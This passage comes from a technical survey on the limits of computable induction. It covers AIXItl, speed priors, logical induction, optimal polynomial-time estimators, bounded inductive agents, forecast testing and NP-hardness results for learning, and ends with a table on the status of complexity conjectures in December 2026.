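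Hutter admits that the bounds on these constants are "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning about notation that omits constants. Schmidhuber calls the optimality of both methods an academic exercise. Both guarantees also compare the search only with the fastest program for the problem, so if that program takes exponential time, the search does too.

### AIXItl

Hutter introduced AIXItl in the same paper as AIXI. The t is a limit on the running time per action, and the l is a limit on the length of the programs it considers. The basic idea is to run every program of up to l bits for t steps and use the best output. Deciding which output is best is hard because the natural measure is expected reward under the mixture, which is uncomputable.

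Each program in AIXItl has to output an action and an estimate of its own future reward. A program qualifies only if there is a proof, within some length limit, that its estimates never exceed its expected reward under the mixture. Without this condition, a useless program could have its action chosen every time by printing a huge number. AIXItl first checks all strings up to the proof limit and keeps the programs that have valid proofs. At each later step, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

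Each step of AIXItl takes about t · 2^l operations, or about 10^307 for programs of up to 1,000 bits and a million operations each. The search for proofs happens only once, but it takes more operations than all the steps AIXItl could ever take in practice, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

AIXItl guarantees that, at every step, its estimate of expected reward is at least as high as that of any qualifying program within the limits. It would ignore a program that plays superb chess if there were no short proof of how much reward that program can expect. AIXItl may also switch programs at any step, which is like replacing a chess player in the middle of a game.

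AIXI's value as a target is also in doubt. One argument in its favour was that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Even an agent that repeats the same action forever qualifies, because some environments reward that behaviour. Leike concludes that this undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI.

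### Speed priors

Another approach is to give slow programs less weight in Solomonoff's mixture. Jürgen Schmidhuber called the result a speed prior. *The New AI* argues that whatever produced the data probably had limited computing resources, so all the strings that take more than t steps to compute should have a total probability of at most about 1/t. Schmidhuber also applies this to physics. He predicts that radioactive decay only looks random and follows a fast pseudorandom generator, and that large quantum computers will not work well.

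Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse Schmidhuber's prior and propose a variant. If a program of length l takes t steps to print x, its contribution to the probability of x is, up to a constant factor,

- 2^(−2l)/t in Schmidhuber's prior, and
- 2^(−l)/t in the variant.

In the variant, ten extra bits lower a program's weight as much as a 1,024-fold increase in running time. A 100-bit program that takes a thousand steps therefore has about the same weight as a 90-bit program that takes a million. Schmidhuber's prior penalises length twice as heavily, so the 90-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of the 100-bit one.

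The loss bound follows from dominance, as it did for Solomonoff's mixture. The variant's total log loss on a sequence is at most l + log2(t) bits, where l is the length and t the running time of any program that prints the sequence. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print n symbols. After a million symbols, the variant has lost at most 140 bits, compared with at most 100 for Solomonoff's mixture. On any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, both speed priors make O(log n) errors in the first n symbols.

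Schmidhuber's prior and the variant differ on random sources. A typical string of n coin tosses has no program much shorter than n bits. In the variant, an n-bit program still contributes about 2^(−n)/t, which is close to the string's true probability of 2^(−n). In Schmidhuber's prior it contributes only 2^(−2n)/t, so the proof allows an extra loss of about one bit per symbol, which is no guarantee. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior fails on random sources, but they leave the question open.

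| | Schmidhuber's prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts all polynomial-time deterministic sequences | yes | yes |
| Predicts all polynomial-time random sources | unknown | yes |
| Proved time limit for any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Proved time limit along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |
| Polynomial time on every string | impossible | impossible |

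Doubly exponential means growth like 2^(2^n), which is already about 10^308 at n = 10.

The proof of the last row uses the trick from the start of this section. Suppose a program could compute a good approximation to one of the priors in polynomial time. Then another polynomial-time program could always print the symbol that is less likely under the prior. The prior would err at every step of this sequence, even though it should make few errors on any sequence that a polynomial-time program prints. Unlike most hardness results, this one doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. The same argument shows that any method that makes few errors on every polynomial-time sequence, whether or not it uses a speed prior, must itself take more than polynomial time.

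A more limited method can avoid this problem. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk, who fixed a polynomial limit on running time in advance and let the length of a source's description grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A polynomial-time method can then predict every source within these limits. But the limit on description length grows slowly. If it is log2(n) bits after n symbols, it reaches 20 bits after about a million symbols and 100 bits only after about 10^30.

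The "polynomial" entry in the table is also less encouraging than it looks, because the proved time bound includes a factor of 2^(2l), where l is the length in bits of the program that generates the sequence. For a 100-bit program, that factor is about 10^60.

Penalising slow programs doesn't help with the 256-bit seed either, because the 3,256-bit program that prints the generator's output is fast. If that program takes a billion steps, the variant's total loss is at most about 3,286 bits, nearly as low as that of Solomonoff's mixture, so a fast program can't compute the variant's predictions any more than it can the mixture's. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), the problem is quite general, and roughly speaking, a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's mixture can be computed efficiently if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

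### Strong predictors cannot be simple

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg asked whether a short, computable method with unlimited time could come close to Solomonoff induction. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making errors. For any computable predictor, a program can run a copy of it and always print the opposite of its prediction. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every computable predictor is always wrong on some sequence about as simple as itself. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

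Simple predictors can still learn some complex sequences. A short program that looks for repetition can learn any sequence that repeats forever, even if the repeated block is a million random digits. But no short program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Solomonoff induction has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, which is possible only because it is uncomputable.

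Predictors with close to the minimum complexity exist. Legg's construction runs all programs of up to n bits and has built into it the number of those programs that print forever. No general method can compute that number, so the proof shows that the predictor exists without giving a way to build it. Legg also shows that, beyond a moderate complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that a particular predictor is this powerful. The argument resembles Berry's paradox. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for the first one and imitate the predictor it describes, which would make that predictor simple after all.

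How much this matters depends on whether the source of the data runs a copy of the predictor and does the opposite, which an opponent in a game might try to do but the weather does not. Producing a sequence that defeats a predictor takes longer than making the predictions, because the sequence's program has to run the predictor first. A short predictor can therefore still learn every sequence from sources much faster than itself, for instance by running all programs of up to 50 bits with a limit on their steps. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for complexity measures that count running time, so a powerful predictor can be short if it is slow.

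### What a constant can hide

The factor 2^l in Levin search, where l is the length of the program, doesn't change as the input grows, so big-O notation omits it as a constant. But in induction the learner is trying to find the program, and the program's length is a natural measure of how hard the problem is. An efficient PAC learner, for example, must run in time polynomial in the size of the rule. By that standard, Levin search and AIXItl are both exponential-time algorithms.

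Schmidhuber proposes a stricter standard called bias-optimality, which takes constants into account. A search is bias-optimal if it is guaranteed to find any solution whose running time is at most the solution's initial probability times the total time available. The search can still be very slow if the initial probabilities are poor. If a solution starts with a probability of 2^(−100), a bias-optimal search may still need 2^100 times the solution's running time to find it.

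Defenders of the ideals reply that a definition can be useful even if nobody can compute it. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, argues that AIXI solves the conceptual problems of AI and leaves "only" computational ones (the quotation marks are his). Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because it is hard even to state exactly what good driving is. Hutter compares AIXI to minimax, the rule for perfect play in chess, which real chess programs approximate. Solomonoff's theory also prompted much research on practical approximations, including context tree weighting (a fast prediction method) and MC-AIXI (a scaled-down agent).

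Newer work supports the ideal as a standard of comparison. Ebtekar and colleagues study a version of Solomonoff induction with access to answers about the halting problem. They prove that its regret against any predictor is at most the amount of information that predictor already contained about the data, so a predictor with no such information cannot beat it. Sterkenburg (2026) reports in *Solomonoff induction* that researchers now regularly use the theory in attempts to explain why deep learning works.

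The chess comparison is fair, but it also shows how much the ideal leaves out. Minimax defines the best move, but a chess program gets its strength from judging unfinished positions and choosing which lines to skip, and minimax includes no method for either. Hutter's argument is strongest for tasks like driving, where defining the solution is a real part of the problem. For the seeded generator, the definition is already clear and the whole difficulty is the search.

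## Theories of induction judged by polynomial-time tests

A forecaster who gives every bit of a secure pseudorandom generator's output a probability of 1/2 does badly by Solomonoff's standard, but no polynomial-time test can find a flaw in the forecasts. Some theories define good reasoning by whether it passes time-limited tests, and some of them limit the reasoner's time too. Most of these theories started from uncertainty about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory rules out by assuming logical omniscience.

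### Logical induction

Most people would say that the 10^100th decimal digit of π has a 10% chance of being a 7, but perfectly consistent probabilities would have to be 0 or 1, because the digit is fixed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory that supports the 10% answer.

Each day, a reasoner posts prices for sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process confirms theorems one at a time. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. Each trader is a program that writes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, and the orders can depend on that day's prices.

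A trader's net worth depends on which of the open sentences are true, so it is calculated for every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems proved so far under the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all these labellings and all days, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

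If "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents a day once the sentence was proved. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, neither A nor B is provable, and the prices are 20 cents for A and 30 cents for B. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every labelling of A and B as true or false that fits the theorem.

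The criterion weakens that of the Dutch book argument, which says that rational people's probabilities should never let a bookmaker take their money for certain. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem they don't know can always do this. Garrabrant and colleagues count only bookmakers whose strategies run in polynomial time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the theory, explains why this is still demanding. If a polynomial-time method finds a pattern in which sentences are true, and the prices don't reflect it, some trader can use the method to exploit the market.

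### Pricing a distant digit

One example is a series of claims, one for each day, that a particular digit of π is a 7. The claims are easy to write down, but the positions of the digits grow so fast that nobody can compute the digit in the nth claim by day n.

If the price of the new claim keeps dropping to 5 cents, a trader can buy a share each time. If no efficient rule can pick out digits that are 7 unusually often or rarely, about a tenth of the shares will pay $1. A thousand shares then cost $50 and return about $100. If the price keeps rising to 15 cents, the trader can sell a thousand shares for $150 and later pay out about $100. The trader has to limit its open bets to keep losses small in a bad run, but over time either strategy earns an unlimited amount. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. Much later, when someone computes the digit, the price of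 that claim moves to $0 or $1.

The result applies only if the digits look random even when tested with rules that use the market's own prices, and nobody has proved this for π.

The reasoner has to find patterns where they exist. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Running the program proves this for any single input, but no general proof exists. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability the reasoner assigns on day n to the claim about input n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run. The sum of the probabilities it assigns to the three separate outputs also approaches 1, even if it can't tell which output is right.

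The criterion also handles some paradoxes, such as the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders would profit by buying it, and false otherwise, so they would profit by selling it. The theory requires traders' orders to change continuously with the price, so they can't react to arbitrarily small differences, and the price of such sentences converges to 50 cents.

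### How the market sets its prices

The algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping the program when it reaches the time limit the polynomial sets. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could exceed it. Then it merges the traders into one, in which trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). Only the first n traders take part on day n.

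Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. One could adjust prices by raising the price of everything the trader wants to buy and lowering the price of everything it wants to sell. Since the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make money. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these by trying one list of fractions after another.

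The large trader's total gain therefore stays below $1. Its net worth is at least 2^(−k−b) times that of trader k with budget b, minus $2. If any trader could gain without limit, the large trader would too, which would contradict the $1 bound. This is the dominance argument for Solomonoff's mixture, with traders instead of sources.

### What logical induction lacks

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They give no running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

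No logical inductor can run in polynomial time, and the argument is much the same as the one against fast speed priors. If the prices were computable in polynomial time, a trader could compute the paradoxical sentence's price in advance, buy if it was below 50 cents, sell otherwise, and make at least 50 cents each time. The continuity rule wouldn't prevent this, because the trader would fix its order before seeing the market's price.

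There is also no computable bound on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident of a theorem. Such a bound would let a program decide whether any sentence is a theorem, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was still too low once the bound had passed. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem stays below $1 even in the limit, so either the search or the check would always succeed. But no program can decide this for a theory as strong as arithmetic.

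The guarantees therefore concern only the long run. Someone could replace all the prices on day 23 with zeros, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion. The theory also gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task, a related gap listed in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

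*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) applies a time limit to the reasoner as well. The motivating example is a bet about a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend offers 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about one in every 15.8 numbers of this size is prime, and you can see that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Ruling those out multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which gives about 24%. That makes the bet a very good one, although you would lose it, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

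The 24% depends on how much time you have. If you also check 7, the probability rises to about 28%, and if you get as far as 271 it falls to zero. Kosoy's definition makes "the right probability for someone with limited time" precise. Questions x of size k come from some distribution, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

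average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k^d for every fixed d. (Kosoy also studies weaker conditions on ε.)

A simple example comes from cryptography. Many one-way functions have a hard-core bit, which is easy to compute from the input but which no fast program can guess from the output noticeably better than chance. An estimator that always answers 1/2 has an average squared error of 0.25. An estimator that could guess the bit correctly 60% of the time could answer 0.6 when it guessed 1 and 0.4 when it guessed 0, which would reduce the error to 0.24. No fast estimator can do this, so 1/2 is optimal among fast estimators, even though the output may completely determine the bit.

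These estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated, so when the estimate is near 30%, the answer is yes about 30% of the time. They add up correctly for mutually exclusive events. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average.

Optimal estimators don't always exist. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer. Then at each size, either the program that always outputs 0 or the one that always outputs 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to match the better of the two at nearly every size, so it must essentially solve the problem. If no fast program can solve it, there is no optimal estimator.

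Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in two broad cases under a weaker condition on ε. This condition allows the excess error to stay large as the time budget grows, but only over a limited number of successive squarings of the budget.

In the first case, the estimator gets a short piece of advice that depends only on the size of the question and the time allowed. Every problem then has an optimal estimator, because the advice can be the best short program. But finding that program may take a great deal of computation or be impossible.

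The second case needs no advice if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. For example, it can multiply two random primes to make a question about the last digits of the smaller one. The estimator generates practice questions this way, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error. The length limit grows only logarithmically, so the number of programs stays polynomial. As with Levin search, this can still be impractical if the useful program is long.

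### Bounded inductive agents

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. The agent's critics are hypotheses, programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward.

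A bounded inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and in those tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a fixed payment, which varies from round to round, and a distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed payment and promises exactly that amount. Following it always yields what it promises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, choosing them yields 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate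 must eventually be at least 0.49. The same reasoning applies to any promise below 0.5. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn the larger of 0.5 and the fixed payment on average. It can do this only by nearly always taking the digit when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5.

Their algorithm runs an auction in every round. Hypotheses bid the reward they promise, up to the money they have. The winner pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up to infinity over time, so that even one with a bad record gets more chances.

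The auction runs much faster than the logical induction market. For example, if each hypothesis takes at most about t² steps in round t, the agent can run in about t² · log log t steps, and any other slowly growing factor could replace log log t. The agent needs such a factor because if it ran within the same limit as the hypotheses, one of them could simulate it, recommend a different option and promise more. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test that hypothesis.

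A slowly growing factor also means that the agent adds hypotheses slowly, since the time limit lets it run only about log log t of them in round t. Even if the factor were t, a 100-bit hypothesis could be about number 2^100 on the list, which the agent would never reach in practice.

Oesterheld and colleagues have a good reason not to use regret as their standard. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that always takes the first option has a regret of 0.5 per round, because the second option's reward is 1 in each of those rounds. But if the agent switched, that reward would be 0. A bounded inductive agent learns to take the first option. Regret would be a workable standard if the agent could toss coins that the environment can't predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality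 should require randomising.

The criterion also allows two such agents playing a game against each other to settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Forecasters who know nothing

The critics so far have been competitors with no more information than the reasoner, but a critic can also be an examiner who sees the outcomes before giving a verdict. One natural test of a weather forecaster is calibration, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a method that needs no knowledge of meteorology and, by choosing its forecasts partly at random, passes this test on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

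Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that other tests have the same weakness. If a test gives a verdict after a finite number of days and passes anyone who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are, with probability at least 1 − ε, then a randomised forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence. Against any known random process, the forecaster can pass with this probability by announcing the true probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy does as well against every process.

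Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the forecaster's computing time. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows how much this matters. In one test, the examiner reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a number m followed by a list of numbers that may be its prime factors. The forecaster fails only if the list is correct and the forecasts gave that list a probability below ε once m was known. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities rarely fails, because failing requires an event with a true probability below ε to happen.

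A forecaster who knows nothing has to pass even when nature always produces the correct factors. The forecasts must then give those factors a probability of at least ε for every m. Anyone could then factor m by drawing random lists from the forecasts and checking them by multiplication. With ε = 1%, 500 draws would succeed more than 99% of the time. Fooling the test is therefore at least as hard as factoring, although the test can run in linear time. The process that generates the data can also be fast, since it only has to pick two large primes and output their product followed by the primes.

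A large quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, but Fortnow and Vohra have a second linear-time test for this case. Fooling it requires solving PSPACE-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. They conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasters. That seems right as an answer to the theorem, but real weather data don't encode factorisations, and their tests would pass almost any forecaster on ordinary data.

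### The theories compared

| Theory | Who has limited time | Guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Traders | No trader makes unlimited gains from limited risk | Computable, but more than polynomial |
| Optimal estimators | Estimator and rivals | Squared error close to the best of any fast rival, where an optimal estimator exists | Polynomial, sometimes with advice |
| Bounded inductive agents | Hypotheses, and the agent almost as tightly | Any hypothesis that keeps promising more fails its tests | Slightly more than the hypotheses' limit |
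| Sandroni's forecaster | Nobody | Passes a given test without any knowledge | Not polynomial for some fast tests, if factoring is hard |

The theories differ on the generator with the 256-bit seed. Suppose a logical inductor receives the generator's bits one at a time. One of its traders is a fast program that contains the generator's code and the right seed, so the inductor must eventually predict the bits. But trader number k doesn't start trading until day k. If the traders are listed from shortest program to longest, a trader of 3,256 bits starts on about day 10^980.

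Kosoy's definition lets the seeds get longer as the questions get larger, so no single program can contain them all, and a probability of 1/2 for every next bit is optimal. An examiner like Fortnow and Vohra's could still fail those forecasts if the sequence ended with the seed. The examiner could check that the seed produces the earlier bits, then fail any forecaster who had seen the first thousand of them and given the rest a low probability. The forecaster would have needed the seed to predict those bits, but would see it only after them.

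## Worst-case theorems: inductive tasks that are NP-hard

Secure pseudorandom generators can exist only if P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP, or the related assumption RP ≠ NP, is enough to make several ordinary inductive tasks intractable. (RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time program never answers yes wrongly and, when the correct answer is yes, gives it with probability at least one half.) The proofs are reductions that turn an instance of an NP-hard problem into data, so that a fast learner for the data would also solve the problem.

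### Three-term formulas and graph colouring

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Theorists call such a rule a 3-term DNF formula. If there were only one list, a learner could cross out every condition that some successful applicant failed. This doesn't work with three lists, because the learner can't tell from the data which list each successful applicant satisfied.

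Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that no tractable proper learner for these rules exists unless RP = NP. They reduce from the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours always differ. The reduction creates one 0/1 variable per vertex. Each vertex gives an accepted example, with a 0 at that vertex and 1s elsewhere, and each edge gives a rejected example, with 0s at both its ends and 1s elsewhere. An example graph is a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3, with a fourth vertex joined only to vertex 3.

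| Source | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0111 | accept |
| Vertex 2 | 1011 | accept |
| Vertex 3 | 1101 | accept |
| Vertex 4 | 1110 | accept |
| Edge 1–2 | 0011 | reject |
| Edge 1–3 | 0101 | reject |
| Edge 2–3 | 1001 | reject |
| Edge 3–4 | 1100 | reject |

Colour vertices 1 and 4 red, 2 blue and 3 yellow. Each colour gives one term, which requires a 1 at every vertex of a different colour:

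(x2 and x3) or (x1 and x3 and x4) or (x1 and x2 and x4).

The red term, x2 and x3, accepts 0111 and 1110, whose 0s are at red vertices. The two ends of an edge have different colours, so every term requires a 1 at one or both of them. An edge example has 0s at both ends, so no term accepts it.

Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the data gives a 3-colouring of the graph, with each vertex coloured according to a term that accepts its example. If neighbours i and j had the same colour, that term would accept one example with a 0 at i and a 1 at j, and another with the reverse. It could then contain no condition on either variable, so it would also accept the example with 0s at both, which is labelled "reject". A three-term formula therefore fits the data exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring. If vertex 4 is also joined to 1 and 2, neither the formula nor the colouring exists.

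We can use a proper learner as a colouring program by drawing examples at random from the table and requiring an error of at most 10%. Each of the eight examples has a probability of 1/8, so a single mistake would give an error of 12.5%, which exceeds the limit. If some formula fits all eight examples, the learner must therefore find such a formula with high probability.

### The same rules are easy to learn in another form

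The hardness comes entirely from the required form of the answer. A three-term formula holds exactly when, for every way of picking one condition from each list, at least one of the three picked conditions holds. So it can also be written as a 3-CNF formula, a conjunction of clauses with at most three conditions each. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 million possible clauses. An improper learner can start with all of them and, in polynomial time, remove each one that some accepted example violates.

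On the four-vertex data, the remaining clauses amount to "at most one variable is 0". This rule fits the data from every four-vertex graph, whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring. The learner therefore predicts correctly without finding out anything about colourings.

Learning with 3-CNF requires more data. For 100 variables, 95% accuracy and 99% confidence, the standard sample bound is about 6,700 examples if the learner can search the three-term formulas, and about 18 million if it uses 3-CNF. Someone who only wants predictions can use 3-CNF anyway, but a scientist who needs an explanation of a particular form may not be able to.

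### Training a three-node network

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a similar theorem for a tiny neural network with n inputs, two hidden nodes and an output node. Each hidden node outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, and in the simplest version the output node outputs 1 only if both hidden nodes do. Deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP.

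Their reduction starts from the problem of dividing people into two teams so that no committee on a given list falls entirely within one team. Each person has one input. The all-zeros example has label 1, each example with a single 1 has label 0, and each example with 1s for a committee's members has label 1.

If some weights fit the examples, they give a valid division. We can assign each person to the team of a hidden node that outputs 0 on that person's example. Since that node outputs 1 on all zeros, the person's weight must be negative enough to bring the sum down to the threshold or below. If a whole committee were on one team, its members' weights together would bring the sum down even further, and the network would wrongly output 0 for the committee. Conversely, a valid division gives weights that fit. Each node uses −1 for the people on its own team, a large positive weight for everyone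 else, and a threshold of −1/2. Blum and Rivest add a few examples to cover other kinds of output node.

The theorem depends on the network being so small. With one hidden node for each example labelled 1, a network can recognise those examples individually, and its weights are easy to write down. Practitioners usually train networks much larger than the smallest one that would fit the examples, so the theorem doesn't show that their task is hard. But a network that memorises its examples may predict new ones badly, a problem the theorem doesn't address.

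### Drawing conclusions from a known model

Even a learner that already has the right model may be unable to use it. A Bayesian network specifies the probabilities of each variable, such as a disease or symptom, given the values of the variables that directly influence it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard.

Cooper's reduction represents the variables of a 3-SAT formula as fair coins. Each clause has a node that is true if the coins satisfy it, and a final node is true if they satisfy every clause. The probability that the final node is true equals the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. This probability is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and 2^(−50) if it has 50 variables and one solution.

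Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities is also NP-hard, even with an allowed error of 0.49, so the difficulty isn't limited to telling 2^(−50) from 0. Always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, which is only slightly worse.

To see why, suppose the final node is true and ask for the probability that the first coin landed heads. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the true probability is above 0, so some solution has heads there. If the estimate is below 1/2, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has tails. Fix the coin to that side and ask about the next one. After 50 questions every coin is fixed, and checking the resulting assignment shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

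Conditioning on evidence makes approximation hard. Without evidence, a program can estimate a probability by simulating the network a few thousand times and counting outcomes. To condition on observations, it must discard every run that disagrees with them, and if 30 independent observations each have probability 1/2, only about one run in a billion remains. This is a problem for any Bayesian theory of induction, because updating on evidence is its central step.

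### Short programs

The theorems of Pitt and Valiant and of Blum and Rivest both restrict the learner to a narrow class of rules. In 1990 Ker-I Ko asked whether learning is still NP-hard if the learner may output any short, fast program. He also showed that a common style of proof, which treats programs as black boxes, could not answer the question.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is NP-hard under randomised reductions, and some critics of human-level AI have since used the result. The reduction starts from the problem of taking a formula built only from "and" and "or" and finding the smallest number of variables that must be set to true to make it true. For (a or b) and (a or c), the answer is one, because setting a to true is enough.

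Hirahara gives each variable a long random string as a key, then scrambles the labels in the data so that the keys for any set of variables that makes the formula true are enough to unscramble them. A program that contains these keys can predict every label, while one with too few keys can do little better than guess. Random strings can't be compressed, so the length of the shortest good program is roughly the number of keys it needs times the length of each key. A learner that found this program would also find the smallest set of variables that makes the formula true.

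The task stays NP-hard even if the learner's program may be longer than the shortest by a factor that grows with the size of the input, but more slowly than any fixed power of it. Hirahara also proves that computing the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t of a string is NP-hard when some of its symbols are left unspecified. Therefore, unless RP = NP, a polynomial-time version of Solomonoff induction can't always find the shortest fast program that fits the data, or one nearly as short.

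### Why improper learning escapes

Hirahara's theorem doesn't rule out a fully improper learner, which may output a program polynomially longer than the shortest. He notes, however, that mildly improving the factor in his theorem would show that we don't live in Heuristica, the second of Impagliazzo's worlds, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs from any samplable distribution.

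Pitt and Valiant only needed data that no three-term formula fits. To prove improper learning hard, a reduction must quickly produce data whose labels no fast program can predict. A process that does this is close to being a cryptographic device, and nobody knows how to build one from P ≠ NP alone.

In 2008, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao proved that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if there were a standard reduction from an NP-hard problem to improper learning. A standard reduction translates each instance of the NP-hard problem into one learning problem. The hierarchy is a series of ever-larger classes built on top of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it never stops growing. The theorem also covers several kinds of reduction that query the learner more than once. A reduction that made its queries in a fixed number of rounds, each depending on earlier answers,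 would turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function, which would be a major result in cryptography.

Improper learning may still be hard, because the theorem is only about methods of proof, and it leaves some reductions open. But it explains why most NP-hardness theorems about learning concern the form of the learner's answer rather than prediction.

### Noisy labels and the Unique Games Conjecture

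Each hidden node in Blum and Rivest's network computes a half-space. If some half-space fits all the examples, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. But two groups proved in 2006 that when a few labels are wrong, it is NP-hard to find a half-space that agrees with 51% of the examples, even if one exists that agrees with 99%. Always giving the more common label already agrees with at least 50%.

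In 2011 Ilias Diakonikolas, Ryan O'Donnell, Rocco Servedio and Yi Wu extended this to curved boundaries defined by polynomials of any fixed degree. Their proof assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns systems of constraints in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of either determines the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints from systems in which every assignment satisfies very few.

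Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Learning results that assumed the conjecture are now NP-hardness results. This adds little for polynomial boundaries, because Arnab Bhattacharyya, Suprovat Ghoshal and Rishi Saket had already proved a stronger theorem in 2018 without the conjecture. They showed that it is NP-hard to find a polynomial boundary of fixed degree that agrees with 51% of the examples, even if an ordinary half-space agrees with 99%.

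### The finer conjectures after October 2026

NP-hardness doesn't determine whether a problem takes 2^n steps or 2^√n, or whether a quadratic algorithm could be replaced by a faster one. Researchers used stronger conjectures for such questions, and several of those conjectures failed within a few weeks.

| Conjecture | Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms | Open |
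| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 3-SAT with n variables can't be solved in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99 | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0 | Refuted |
| Strong ETH (SETH) | As the permitted clause length grows, the time needed approaches 2^n | Refuted |
| 3SUM | Deciding whether three of n numbers add up to 0 takes about n² steps | Refuted |
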